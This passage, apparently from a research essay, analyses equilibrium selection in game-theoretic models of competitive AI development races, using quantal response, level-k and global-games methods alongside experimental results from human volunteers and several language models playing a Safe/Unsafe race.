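| 2 years | below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17.4% | above 17.4% |
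| 1.5 years | below 9.9% | 9.9% to 14.2% | above 14.2% |
| 1 year | below 11.1% | none | above 11.1% |
| 6 months | below 7.9% | none | above 7.9% |
| 1 month | below 5.2% | none | above 5.2% |

At 10% trust, the harmful delays are between about 10 and 18 months, when every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When news arrives faster, racing forever is no longer certain but remains possible. The chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most 59% with a six-month delay and at most 25% with a one-month delay.

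Trust has no such double effect, since in every row of the table more trust either makes stopping easier or changes nothing. With trust below about 4.7%, the firms race forever even if they learn of a stop instantly. A company might therefore do more good by publishing convincing evidence of how it would respond to a rival's stop than by only making its own stop easier to observe.

### Distrust compared with noise and limited reasoning

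A rational firm in *Racing to Ruin* always makes the best choice given what it knows. It knows how common each type of firm is, but not which type it faces. Quantal response equilibrium can also represent private reasons instead of mistakes, but these usually shift payoffs a little in either direction and change with each decision in a longer race. A firm that never stops has one fixed reason to continue, which lasts for the whole race and doesn't weaken however much the firm stands to lose.

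A firm can therefore learn from not hearing that its rival has stopped. Suppose rational firms are supposed to stop today, but one firm, which puts the chance that its rival is rational at 10%, waits instead. After two years without news that the rival has stopped, the firm should lower that estimate to about 4%. If each failure to stop were just an independent error, the firm could not use it to predict what the rival will do next.

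Fresh errors would even help slightly in this race, because a stop is permanent and a rational rival follows it. If two rational firms were racing forever but each stopped by accident at a rate of 5% a year, both would end up stopping before a disaster about 3% of the time when news takes two years. (This is another new calculation, and it ignores how the firms would adjust to the errors.)

In a level-k model, each firm is sure of what its rival will do, even when it is wrong. In a new calculation using the two-year payoffs, a level-0 firm never stops, and every higher-level firm stops when it hears that its rival has stopped. A level-1 firm is sure that its rival will never stop, so it races for a payoff of 1.18 instead of stopping for 0.74. A level-2 firm is sure that its rival is level 1 and will stop once it does, so it stops immediately for 3.24. A level-3 firm expects its rival to stop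 immediately, so it also stops immediately.

Two level-1 firms therefore race to certain disaster, while two level-2 firms don't race at all. If a level-1 firm faces a level-2 firm, the level-2 firm stops at once, but its rival learns this before a disaster only a third of the time.

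## How each method picks one equilibrium among several

When a race has several equilibria, Nash analysis lists them but doesn't select one. Quantal response equilibrium and level-k reasoning can both select one, because each starts from an assumption about what players do before they have thought about their rivals. In the reference game, both methods select the same equilibrium.

### The reference game

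At a setback risk of 0.6, mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe are both Nash equilibria. The principal branch starts at λ = 0, where each player chooses Safe half the time. Unsafe earns more against a rival who does this, so the Safe share drops below one half as soon as λ rises. The share can't return to one half, because that would require the two actions to earn the same against a rival who picks each half the time, and at this risk they don't. The only Nash equilibrium with a Safe share below one half is mutual Unsafe, so the branch must end there. The safe equilibrium lies on a separate path and exists only when λ is high enough.

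The same argument works in reverse above p ≈ 0.660, where Safe is the better action against a random rival. The change is abrupt for fairly precise players. A new calculation from the published payoffs shows that, at λ = 0.2, the Safe share on the principal branch rises from 1.4% at a risk of 0.6 to 99% at a risk of 0.7.

Level-k reasoning also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, and it does so in one step. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent to choose at random, and the best response to that is the risk-dominant action by definition. Players at all higher levels choose the same action.

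A different assumption about level-0 players can reverse this. At a risk of 0.6, if level-0 players choose Safe more than 67.8% of the time, level 1 and all higher levels play Safe. This threshold is about 85% at a risk of 0.55 and 53% at 0.65.

Real players choose the risk-dominant action less often than either method suggests. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a two-action experiment in which one equilibrium was both risk-dominant and better for everyone, yet only half the subjects chose the action that leads to it.

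### Penalties that work only on paper

A regulator who relies on Nash analysis might stop raising penalties too early. Suppose the setback risk is 0.1 and inspectors sometimes confiscate everything that an unsafe winner has earned, including one who shares the prize. Mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium once the chance of confiscation reaches 46%. Both methods still pick Unsafe until it reaches 62%. In between, the regulator could correctly say that no lab would gain by abandoning mutual safety, and labs that were unsure of each other would race anyway. (All figures here are new calculations from the reference game.)

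The size of this gap depends on the kind of penalty. If the regulator charges a fixed fine for playing Unsafe, mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium at an expected fine of 50.4 points and risk-dominant at 53.1, only 5% more. Confiscation takes an expected 109 points from a lab that beats a safe rival but only 61 from one that ties with an unsafe rival, whereas a fixed fine takes the same amount from both. Confiscation is therefore weakest against a lab that expects others to race, which is the lab the regulator most needs to persuade.

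### A race with a continuum of equilibria

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a race with far more equilibria. Each lab chooses how reckless to be with its technology. If the most reckless lab exceeds an unknown critical level, a catastrophe happens and every lab loses 1. Otherwise the labs compete for a prize, and a more reckless lab is more likely to win. Unlike in the Armstrong race, the danger depends on the most reckless lab whether or not it wins, so a careful winner doesn't make the world safe.

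A lab that is more careful than its rival gives up some chance of winning without gaining any safety. It always does better by matching its rival's recklessness, so all labs are equally reckless in every pure-strategy equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently.

Consider two labs and a prize worth 1, which is as good as a catastrophe is bad. Let the probability of catastrophe equal the higher recklessness, up to a cap of 0.9, and let each lab win in proportion to its own recklessness. Against a rival at t, a lab that chooses r ≥ t has an expected payoff of

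(1 − r) × r/(r + t) − r

which is largest at r = √(t(1 + t)/2) − t, provided that this is at least t. The two are equal at t = 1/7. Below 1/7 a lab wants to be more reckless than its rival, and from 1/7 upwards it wants to match it exactly. Every level from 1/7 to 0.9 is therefore an equilibrium. The chance of catastrophe could be 14% or 90%, and Nash analysis alone can't say which.

Polborn cites an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players in games of this kind naturally settle on the best equilibrium, here 1/7. Polborn also notes that 1/7 is the only equilibrium left if the labs move one after the other, because the first lab can choose 1/7 knowing that the second will match it.

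In level-k reasoning, the equilibrium selected depends on how level-0 labs are assumed to behave, not on the common good. According to a new calculation from these payoffs, if a level-0 lab is equally likely to choose any recklessness between 0 and 0.9, a level-1 lab does best at about 0.24. Labs at level 2 and above choose the same value. This is far below the level-0 average of 0.45 because a lab's own recklessness raises the danger only when it is the higher of the two.

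If a careful level-0 starts at 0.05, level 1 is at 0.11, level 2 at 0.138 and level 3 at 0.142, with higher levels approaching 1/7 from below. If level-0 is at 0.6, every higher level is at 0.6 too. When the starting point is an equilibrium, extra reasoning changes nothing, so the method only returns the modeller's assumption. In the Armstrong race, by contrast, further steps moved the labs towards a single answer.

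### Minimum-effort games

Economists have run laboratory experiments on the minimum-effort game, which is closely related to Polborn's race. Each player chooses an effort and receives the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own. If c is between 0 and 1 and everyone chooses the same effort, no player gains by raising or lowering theirs, so any common effort is an equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

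Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, solved this game with logit noise and found just one equilibrium, a probability distribution over efforts. As the noise vanishes, the distribution converges to an outcome analogous to the risk-dominant one. With n players, this outcome is the highest possible effort if nc is below 1 and the lowest if nc is above 1.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose the noise is small and everyone's effort is close to the same level. A player who tries slightly harder raises the group's minimum only if their effort was the lowest, which has probability 1/n. An extra unit of effort therefore earns 1/n on average and costs c. If 1/n is greater than c, efforts drift upwards until they reach the limit.

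In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) tested this with students who chose efforts between 110 and 170. In the two-player version, each session had ten students, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. Effort cost either 1/4 or 3/4 of a penny per unit. Nash equilibrium allows any common effort at both costs, but average effort in the last three rounds was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. A logit model with one noise parameter, fitted to these data, gave averages of 154 and 126.

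Goeree and Holt then used the same parameter to predict a game with three players. The predicted average was 129 for the high-cost session, which ended close to that, and 154 for the low-cost session, where everyone settled on 170. In one of the two-player high-cost sessions, the average fell to 112, apparently because early choices had made people pessimistic. The model predicts averages across groups well, but an individual group's history can move its choices away from the prediction.

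Level-k fits the final averages about as well, and without a fitted parameter. In a new calculation for the two-player game, a level-1 player facing a level-0 player who chooses at random picks 155 at the low cost and 125 at the high cost, and all higher levels make the same choices. But level-1 players should choose this way from the first round, and first-round efforts at the two costs did not differ significantly from each other or from random choice. A clear gap between them appeared only by the fifth round.

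That pattern suggests learning more than advance reasoning. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) models people who keep adjusting their choices towards higher payoffs, with random errors. They settle into a logit equilibrium without calculating it. Labs would need to make repeated, comparable decisions to reach one this way.

### More labs make the chosen equilibrium worse

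The small-noise argument also applies to Polborn's race. The results in this part are new calculations from Polborn's payoffs, under the assumption that choices cluster around a single level as noise vanishes.

Suppose two labs are both close to recklessness r. If one lab becomes slightly more reckless, its chance of winning always improves, which is worth (1 − r)/(4r) per unit. The increase raises the danger only if that lab is the more reckless one, which is true half the time. In that case it lowers the lab's payoff by 1.5 per unit, because a catastrophe means losing 1 plus the half share of the prize. The average loss is therefore 0.75 per unit, which equals the gain when r = 1/4, and the labs drift toward that level from either side. In minimum-effort games, players drift all the way to a limit because the gain and loss per unit do not change with the level of effort.

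Under quantal response, noisy labs end up at 0.25, close to the 0.24 that level-k gives when level-0 labs choose at random. Neither method picks the best equilibrium, and both results are far below the cap.

With N labs, the balance moves to r = (N − 1)/(2N). The next table compares this with the lowest equilibrium.

| Labs | Lowest equilibrium chance of catastrophe | Chance in the equilibrium picked by small noise |
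|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 33% |
| 4 | 13% | 38% |
| 10 | 8% | 45% |

One of Polborn's main conclusions is that two competitors are the worst case, and that adding more never makes the best equilibrium worse and often makes it safer. But the equilibrium that quantal response selects becomes more dangerous as labs are added. Each lab is then less likely to be the most reckless, so pushing a little further is less likely to increase the danger. Level-k reasoning also predicts more risk-taking with more labs, with a level-1 lab choosing about 0.35 when there are three.

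Polborn proves that only the lab with the most to gain from winning affects which levels can be equilibria. But the other lab's preferences can affect which equilibrium small noise picks. If the second lab values the prize at only 0.1, the lowest equilibrium stays at 1/7, while the level picked by small noise falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A cautious competitor can therefore make the race safer even if it can't rule out any of the reckless equilibria.

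Nobody seems to have run Polborn's race as an experiment. If people behaved as they did in the minimum-effort sessions, they would start around the middle of the range and drift down towards one quarter over several rounds, but they couldn't repeat a race that ended in a catastrophe.

### Racing or keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again, which makes the choice of equilibrium much harder to calculate. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria exactly when the effective hazard lies between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would make a race as valuable to the firms as it is under the model's changing risk. Here a is the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, b is the rate at which its rival's progress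 lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

Below the lower limit, two firms that slow down together lose more from forgone growth than they gain from avoiding danger. Above the upper limit, a firm prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, each firm wants to do what the other does.

In one example, a is 2, b is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. When two firms start level with each other and with safety, each earns 0.400 if both keep pace and 0.345 if both race, measured against their initial profit rate. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival catches up, and then resumes the race, earns 0.340 instead of 0.345, so it has no reason to slow down on its own.

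A crude simplification shows which equilibrium each method might pick. It keeps the same numbers, but disasters arrive at a constant rate of 0.9 whenever the leading technology is ahead of safety. Each firm deploys its models after a lag, and its rival sees its progress only then. Each firm also commits in advance either to race forever or to keep pace until it sees its rival break away, and then race. With a lag of 0.3 units of time, the row firm's payoffs are as follows.

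| | Rival keeps pace | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace | 0.400 | 0.284 |
| Race | 0.382 | 0.345 |

(These are new calculations from the published formulas. In one unit of time, a racing firm whose rival stood still would multiply its profits by about seven.)

Keeping pace is an equilibrium here, but a firm should choose it only if it thinks its rival is more than 77% likely to do the same. Both methods start from even odds, so both select racing. Keeping pace is an equilibrium for lags up to about 0.61, but it is risk-dominant only for lags below about 0.13. A monitoring system designed only to make keeping pace an equilibrium could therefore be more than four times too slow for either method to select it.

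Re-solving the full model would take much more work, because firms can change speed at any moment and their strategies can depend on each firm's progress. Fudenberg and Koh need special rules even to define what happens when strategies change abruptly. For example, if two firms race except when they are exactly level with safety, they could either stay at that point or pass through it.

A quantal response version would first have to divide time into periods, and the length of the period would affect the answer. Halving the period roughly halves what a firm can gain or lose in a single decision, so at a fixed λ each decision becomes more random. With very short periods, firms would choose between racing and pausing almost at random. Profits in the model also grow without limit, so at a fixed λ the firms' decisions would become less and less random as they got richer. A modeller could avoid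 this by measuring payoffs relative to current profits, but that would add an assumption about how people make mistakes.

Once those choices are settled, quantal response can pick an equilibrium using an existing method. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method*, prove that a path leads from random choice to a single equilibrium in games with finitely many states and discounted payoffs, and the software package sGameSolver can follow it. Level-k would need only an assumption about level-0, but that assumption would determine which equilibrium it picks. In the middle region, if level-0 firms race regardless of what their rivals do, firms at every higher level will race too. If level-0 firms instead follow the equilibrium strategy of keeping pace, firms at every higher level can do the same.

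### Where the single answer comes from

Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proves for a wide class of noise rules that the principal branch nearly always ends at a single Nash equilibrium. This way of choosing an equilibrium is not fully objective, because the branch is special only in starting at random choice, which, like a random level-0, depends on how the modeller lists the options.

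Suppose a lab in the reference game can work safely in three ways that earn the same, with tests run by its own staff, by a contractor or by a government institute. Random choice then gives Safe a starting share of 75%, which is above the 67.8% needed at a risk of 0.6, and both methods pick Safe. With only two versions of Safe, the starting share is 66.7% and both methods pick Unsafe, even though only the number of rows in the table has changed.

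Adding an option that no sensible lab would use can have the same effect. Zhang proves that in any symmetric two-player game, a modeller can make the branch end at any chosen strict symmetric equilibrium (one in which each player would do strictly worse by deviating) by adding one suitable action that is always worse than another. Adding such an action does not change the game's Nash equilibria.

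Extra options can also make the two methods disagree. Suppose the reference game at 60% risk has a third plan called Pause. A lab that pauses makes no progress and earns nothing, so Pause is always worse than Safe. Against a pausing rival, a lab that plays Safe wins the whole prize without risk and earns 109, while one that plays Unsafe earns 48.6 on average. If level 0 picks each plan a third of the time, Safe earns an average of 57.8 against it and Unsafe earns 41.5. Level 1 therefore plays Safe, as do all higher levels.

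The principal branch ends at mutual Unsafe. At λ = 0.03, players choose Safe slightly more often than Unsafe, 46% to 42%. But as they become more precise, they stop pausing, and the advantage that Safe had against pausing rivals disappears. At λ = 0.1 they pause only 3% of the time and play Unsafe 75% of the time. Level-1 players never make this correction, because they believe in their random rival however well they optimise. (These are new calculations, with Pause added to the published payoffs.)

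In Zhang's three-action coordination game, three reasonable criteria each select a different equilibrium. A natural extension of risk dominance selects the first action, because it is the best response to any rival who plays it at least half the time. Level-k with a random level-0 selects the third, which is the best response to a random rival. The principal branch of quantal response equilibria ends at the second. Players come to avoid the first action while their choices are still noisy, and once it is rare, the second earns 4 against an even mix of the second and third, while the third earns 3.5.

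When the two labs have different payoffs, the principal branch may not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if each lab has only two actions. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) show this in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*. The earlier paper *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) states that the branch does lead there in two-player, two-action games.

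Suppose that in the reference game, lab A faces a setback risk of 0.8 and lab B a risk of 0.6, and all of B's payoffs are five times as large. When players are unequal, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Measured in each lab's own units, that product is 34.7 × 10.4 ≈ 361 for mutual Safe and 8.2 × 21.8 ≈ 179 for mutual Unsafe, so Safe is risk-dominant.

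In a new calculation, however, the principal branch ends at mutual Unsafe. Because B has more at stake, it starts responding to payoffs while A is still choosing almost at random, and against a random rival B prefers to race. A then adapts to B's racing by racing too. If B's payoffs were less than about four times as large as A's, the branch would end at mutual Safe.

Level-k reasoning never converges to an equilibrium in this game. At level 1, lab A plays Safe and lab B plays Unsafe. At level 2, each lab responds to the other's level-1 choice, so they swap actions, and at level 3 they swap back. This repeats at every higher level, so two labs at the same level always choose different actions.

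### Global games

Global games, a better-known method introduced by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, pick a single equilibrium without requiring players to make mistakes or stop reasoning early. Each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. In the reference game, for example, each of the two labs could have its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the setback risk. A lab that is sure the risk is above 0.921 plays Safe whatever it expects its rival to do. A lab with a slightly lower estimate knows that its rival's estimate may well be above 0.921, so it plays Safe too, and this reasoning continues to lower and lower estimates. Similar reasoning works upwards from 0.515, below which Unsafe is always better.

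When the errors are small, the two chains meet at a single cutoff. A lab whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, so it expects the rival to play Safe or Unsafe with equal probability. The cutoff is therefore 0.660 again. These even odds come from the labs' uncertainty about each other's information, which justifies them better than a modeller's decision to start from random choice.

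*Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) studies coordinated-attack games, in which an attack succeeds only if enough players join it. Models in which players reason only a limited number of steps explain the main experimental findings under both public and private information, while equilibrium analysis mispredicts the effects of the two kinds of information.

Limited reasoning also weakens the claim that there is a single answer. If level-0 in the reference game is random, level 1 uses the 0.660 cutoff immediately. Suppose instead that level-0 plays Safe 67.8% of the time, which gives level 1 a cutoff of 0.600, and that each lab's estimate of the risk can be off by up to one percentage point either way. By a new calculation, level 2's cutoff is then only 0.604, and the labs would need more than twenty further levels to reach 0.65. The more accurate their estimates,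 the less each level moves the cutoff. Labs with accurate estimates that reason for a few steps would therefore still act mostly on their initial assumptions about each other.

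## What people and language models do in experimental AI races

In the reference game at 60% risk, a safe equilibrium exists only if λ is at least 0.306. We can use an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han to find out how precisely people choose in an AI race. They recruited volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs. The volunteers played the full race on which the reference game is based, choosing Safe or Unsafe in every round. The maximum setback risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. Everyone had passed a comprehension test, and between rounds both players could see each other's last move, earnings, position and accumulated risk.

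From the second round onward, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at 10% risk, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Theory with little noise predicts a much larger drop from 10% to 90% risk. When *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructs the evolutionary model from the experiment at its reference setting, the model predicts shares of 99%, 98% and 2%.

### How weak the effects were

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and they expected people's willingness to gamble to affect how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. People played Safe almost equally often at both risk levels, and a gambling task that everyone completed before the race did not predict their choices in it.

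The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their rival. People played Unsafe more often at 10% than at the other two risks, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The groups also differed in makeup, with about 69% of the people in the 10% group from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, other personal characteristics and the pairing of players. The size of the risk may have had hardly any effect on these volunteers.

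The rival's previous choice mattered more. In the simplest regression that includes it, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This analysis was exploratory, and part of the effect may come from some pairs racing more than others throughout. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds were about 1.9 times as high in the main regression. In a second regression that gives each pair its own baseline, they were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

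The evidence on falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is significant only in regressions that also include the player's first move, and barely so even there. When the player's own last move was Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. All these factors together explain little of the variation from round to round.

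The evolutionary model fits such data only with a lot of noise. At the reference selection intensity of 2, a player almost always copies someone whose strategy earns ten points more. At the best-fitting value of 0.01, the chance of copying that person is 52.5%.

### Fitting λ to two fixed plans

We can estimate λ by putting the observed share of Safe play into the logit equation for the reference game. At 10% risk the Safe share is 0.36, so the advantage of Safe is 5.36 × 0.36 − 55.8, or −53.9 points. The log odds of Safe are ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.575. Dividing the log odds by the advantage gives λ ≈ 0.011.

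At 60% risk the same steps give an advantage of −7.6 points, log odds of −0.233 and λ ≈ 0.031. That is a tenth of what a safe equilibrium needs at this risk. (All the fits here are new calculations from the published payoffs and choice frequencies.)

At 90% risk the method fails, because no λ of zero or above produces 56.4% Unsafe. Against a rival who plays Safe 43.6% of the time, Safe has an advantage of 19.6 points, so noisy players should choose it more than half the time. People chose it less than half the time, which would require a negative λ, as if they preferred the option with the lower payoff.

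A single λ for all three treatments doesn't fit well either. The least-squares estimate is about 0.007, which predicts Unsafe shares of 59%, 51% and 46% at 10%, 60% and 90% risk. The volunteers didn't show this steady decline. Level-k does worse on the same two plans. If level-0 players choose at random, players at every higher level choose Unsafe at 10% and 60% risk and Safe at 90%.

### Choosing round by round

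These fits treat the volunteers as if each had chosen once between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. But the volunteers made a new choice every round, and most mixed the two. At 90% risk, mixing is much better than either fixed plan.

Suppose the race lasts exactly nine rounds, and the rival chooses Unsafe at random in 56.4% of them. A player's expected payoff then depends on how many times the player chooses Unsafe. The following figures are also new calculations from the published rules.

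| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Expected payoff at 90% risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 33.4 |
| 6 | 36.3 |
| 7 | 32.3 |
| 9 | 11.9 |

A player who always chooses Safe almost certainly loses the race, while one who always chooses Unsafe nearly always wins but then has a 90% chance of losing everything. Choosing Unsafe six times is best, because it usually wins the race and leaves a 40% chance of keeping the prize. The volunteers chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, or about five times, so they were close to the best response to each other.

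They still did badly as a group. Two players who choose at random in this way earn about 29 points each, half of what they would earn if both always played Safe.

We can also fit λ to single rounds if we assume that each player picks Unsafe with the same probability in every round, whatever has happened so far. The next table shows how much a player gains on average by switching one round from Safe to Unsafe, and the λ at which that gain produces the observed share of Unsafe choices.

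| Setback risk | Observed Unsafe share | λ with two fixed plans | Gain from one more Unsafe round | λ for single rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 0.011 | 18.6 | 0.031 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 0.031 | 8.8 | 0.026 |
| 90% | 56.4% | none | 3.1 | 0.083 |

Every treatment now has a positive λ. With λ set to 0.03 in all of them, the predicted shares are 64%, 57% and 53%, each within four percentage points of the observed share. The failure at 90% risk is therefore evidence against the two-plan simplification rather than against noisy best responses in general.

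This success is only weak evidence for the model, because a rule that everyone plays Unsafe 60% of the time, whatever the risk, also comes within about four percentage points in every treatment. The single-round model also assumes that people ignore their rival's last move, which seems to be the only thing they responded to. A better version would let choices depend on the history of the race, and would need data from individual rounds.

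For the same reason, these volunteers' choices don't establish whether noise would destroy a safe equilibrium. The threshold of 0.306 applies to a game in which players commit to one plan for the whole race. Someone who chooses carelessly in one round out of nine, with a few pence at stake, might choose such a plan more carefully.

Data on the players' beliefs are also missing, so it is hard to tell whether an Unsafe move was a mistake or a sensible reply to a rival whom the player expected to race. After the race, the volunteers answered an open question about which action they had expected from their competitor. Those answers would help, but Fernández Domingos and Han are leaving the free-text answers out of their public dataset to protect privacy.

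### Earlier R&D races

Economists ran R&D races in the laboratory long before anyone framed one as a race to build AI. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), which studied a repeated patent race where both the technology and the course of the race were uncertain. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) later applied quantal response analysis to an R&D race, an approach similar to the fits above. But in an ordinary patent race, moving faster costs money and does not endanger the winner's prize, so these experiments are more informative about how people respond to a lead than about how they trade speed against safety.

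Experiments on tournaments come closer to that trade-off. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. A lab that is behind in an AI race could face both conditions. The effect also varied with the rules of the contest and with who was playing, so we can't use it to set a general value for λ.

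### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% to 83%, while the average for people was 56%.

| Player | Unsafe share, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
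| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

Individual people differed from each other about as much as the models did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A single model is therefore a poor substitute for a population of people, even if its average matches theirs. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, had almost the same average as the human players, but the rival's last move, the best predictor of a person's choice, helped very little in predicting the model's.

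Noisy best responses can't explain the choices of some of these models. At 10% risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% of the time, although Unsafe has a higher payoff against any rival. In any regular quantal response equilibrium of the reference game, Unsafe's share of choices would be above half. The model may have responded to the word "Unsafe" more than to the payoffs, or it may not have worked the payoffs out.

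Claude Opus 5 had the opposite pattern, with almost no noise. It played Unsafe in nearly every round at low risk and in almost none at high risk. Since its overall rate was one third, it seems to have played Safe at 60% risk too. Both quantal response and level-k select mutual Unsafe in the reference game at that risk, so two copies of this model did better than either method predicts. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe less often as the risk rose, dropping from 100% to 72% and then 54%, which is the direction quantal response predicts for a fixed λ.

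In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so between 83% and 87% of the time. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

It isn't clear whether the models understood the race. The researchers checked comprehension thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time and read a single round's payoff correctly every time. But it correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the prompt spelled out what each choice would do in the current round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%.

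These errors differ from the noise in the logit formula because a model that loses track of who is ahead will make large mistakes as readily as small ones. The seven models in the main comparison are much newer, and some may have tracked the race perfectly, but nobody ran the same check on them.

Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one also raised its Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had practically no relation to Unsafe play, so the instruction's effect on these models is more like that of an order than that of a personality trait.

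### Measured λ and depth in other games

Estimates of λ for language models in other games don't carry over from one game to another. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted λ in a bluffing game, in which each player sees a private number and may claim a higher one, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the bluffing game, λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini among the five models with usable answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was zero for every model they could measure.

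The models cooperated about 90% of the time, so their choices were not random, even though a λ of zero would normally mean that they were. The payoff formula used for the fit favours defection, so a model that steadily cooperates usually chooses the action with the lower calculated payoff, and the fit stops at zero, the lowest value allowed. The same problem arose at 90% risk in the AI race. A low λ can therefore result from a wrong payoff table instead of careless play.

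Their first set of results contained a simpler error. A length limit had cut some language models off before they answered, and the software recorded a fixed move for each missing answer. Kimi K2 had received a λ of 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma largely because the software had entered defection for it. Even with clean data, a model with a fixed rate of bluffing predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did.

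Estimates of reasoning depth vary just as much. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues fitted a noisy cognitive hierarchy to language models' answers in 13 games. GPT-o1 averaged an estimated 4.7 reasoning steps in a game of pure conflict and 0.1 in a prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.1 in the same pure-conflict game and 3.6 in a coordination game. Each estimate rests on 30 answers. In a symmetric game with two actions, those answers provide a single frequency, which cannot determine both depth and noise.

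Models can reason many steps ahead when they know how many steps to take. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models in games in which each level leads to a different action. When the prompt described how deeply the rival was thinking, every model came within one level of the right answer in at least 80% of trials in every game, up to level 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to answer one level too low because it took too few steps, not because it miscalculated any.

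Working out a rival's level from its behaviour was harder. Given 30 of the rival's past moves, with little noise in them, the models chose exactly the right action at least 80% of the time in one game. In an auction they did so less than 20% of the time, though they were usually only one level off. In a bargaining game they were right less than 3% of the time and rarely close. A lab that wants advice about a rival would usually have a record of the rival's past behaviour but not know its level.

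In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) gave eight models a guessing game like Nagel's. Without any information about depth, most models stopped early, usually after three or four steps, although many could go much further. Their depth also depended on the opponent. Against people, most models reasoned two or three steps. Against another language model, five of the eight played the Nash equilibrium, and against a copy of themselves all eight did.

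In a different game, whose equilibrium requires players to randomise, the models settled on one or a few numbers. A setting that makes their text more varied had little effect on this. Repeated answers from the same model to the same question may therefore show very little noise.

Some older models also fail to learn during a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5 models that chose how much to contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. People's contributions decline as they see others giving less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models also didn't cut back in the final round, even though the prompt had announced it. The paper is a working draft about one family of models, and the result may not hold for stronger ones.

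### If labs or states take advice from AI

The evidence only partly supports the idea that a lab or government that consults a language model will play closer to Nash equilibrium. A good model can calculate best responses more reliably than most people, so it should remove some of the errors that quantal response describes. But calculating a best response still requires an assumption about the rival, and in the experiments the model's advice depended heavily on that assumption.

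Suppose two labs in the Armstrong race each ask a language model how much safety to choose, and both models start their reasoning from a fully safe rival. If the models treat the rivals as ordinary human managers and reason two steps, the chance of disaster is 30%. If each model expects the other lab to use a similar model and goes straight to the Nash equilibrium, the chance rises to 50%. If the models start from a reckless rival, the same change lowers the chance from 56% to 50%. Better strategic advice could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the labs believed before they asked.

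People may respond to AI advisers in the same way. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which people guessed significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025). Merely learning that a rival has started to use AI might move a lab closer to the Nash equilibrium.

Shared advice can also help labs coordinate on Safe without an agreement and without guessing how each other thinks. In the reference game at 60% risk, suppose both labs consult a model that always recommends Safe. Each lab should follow the recommendation if it thinks the other is more than 68% likely to do so. Quantal response equilibrium doesn't capture this coordination because it treats the players' errors as independent, while two labs that use the same model may make the same errors at the same time.

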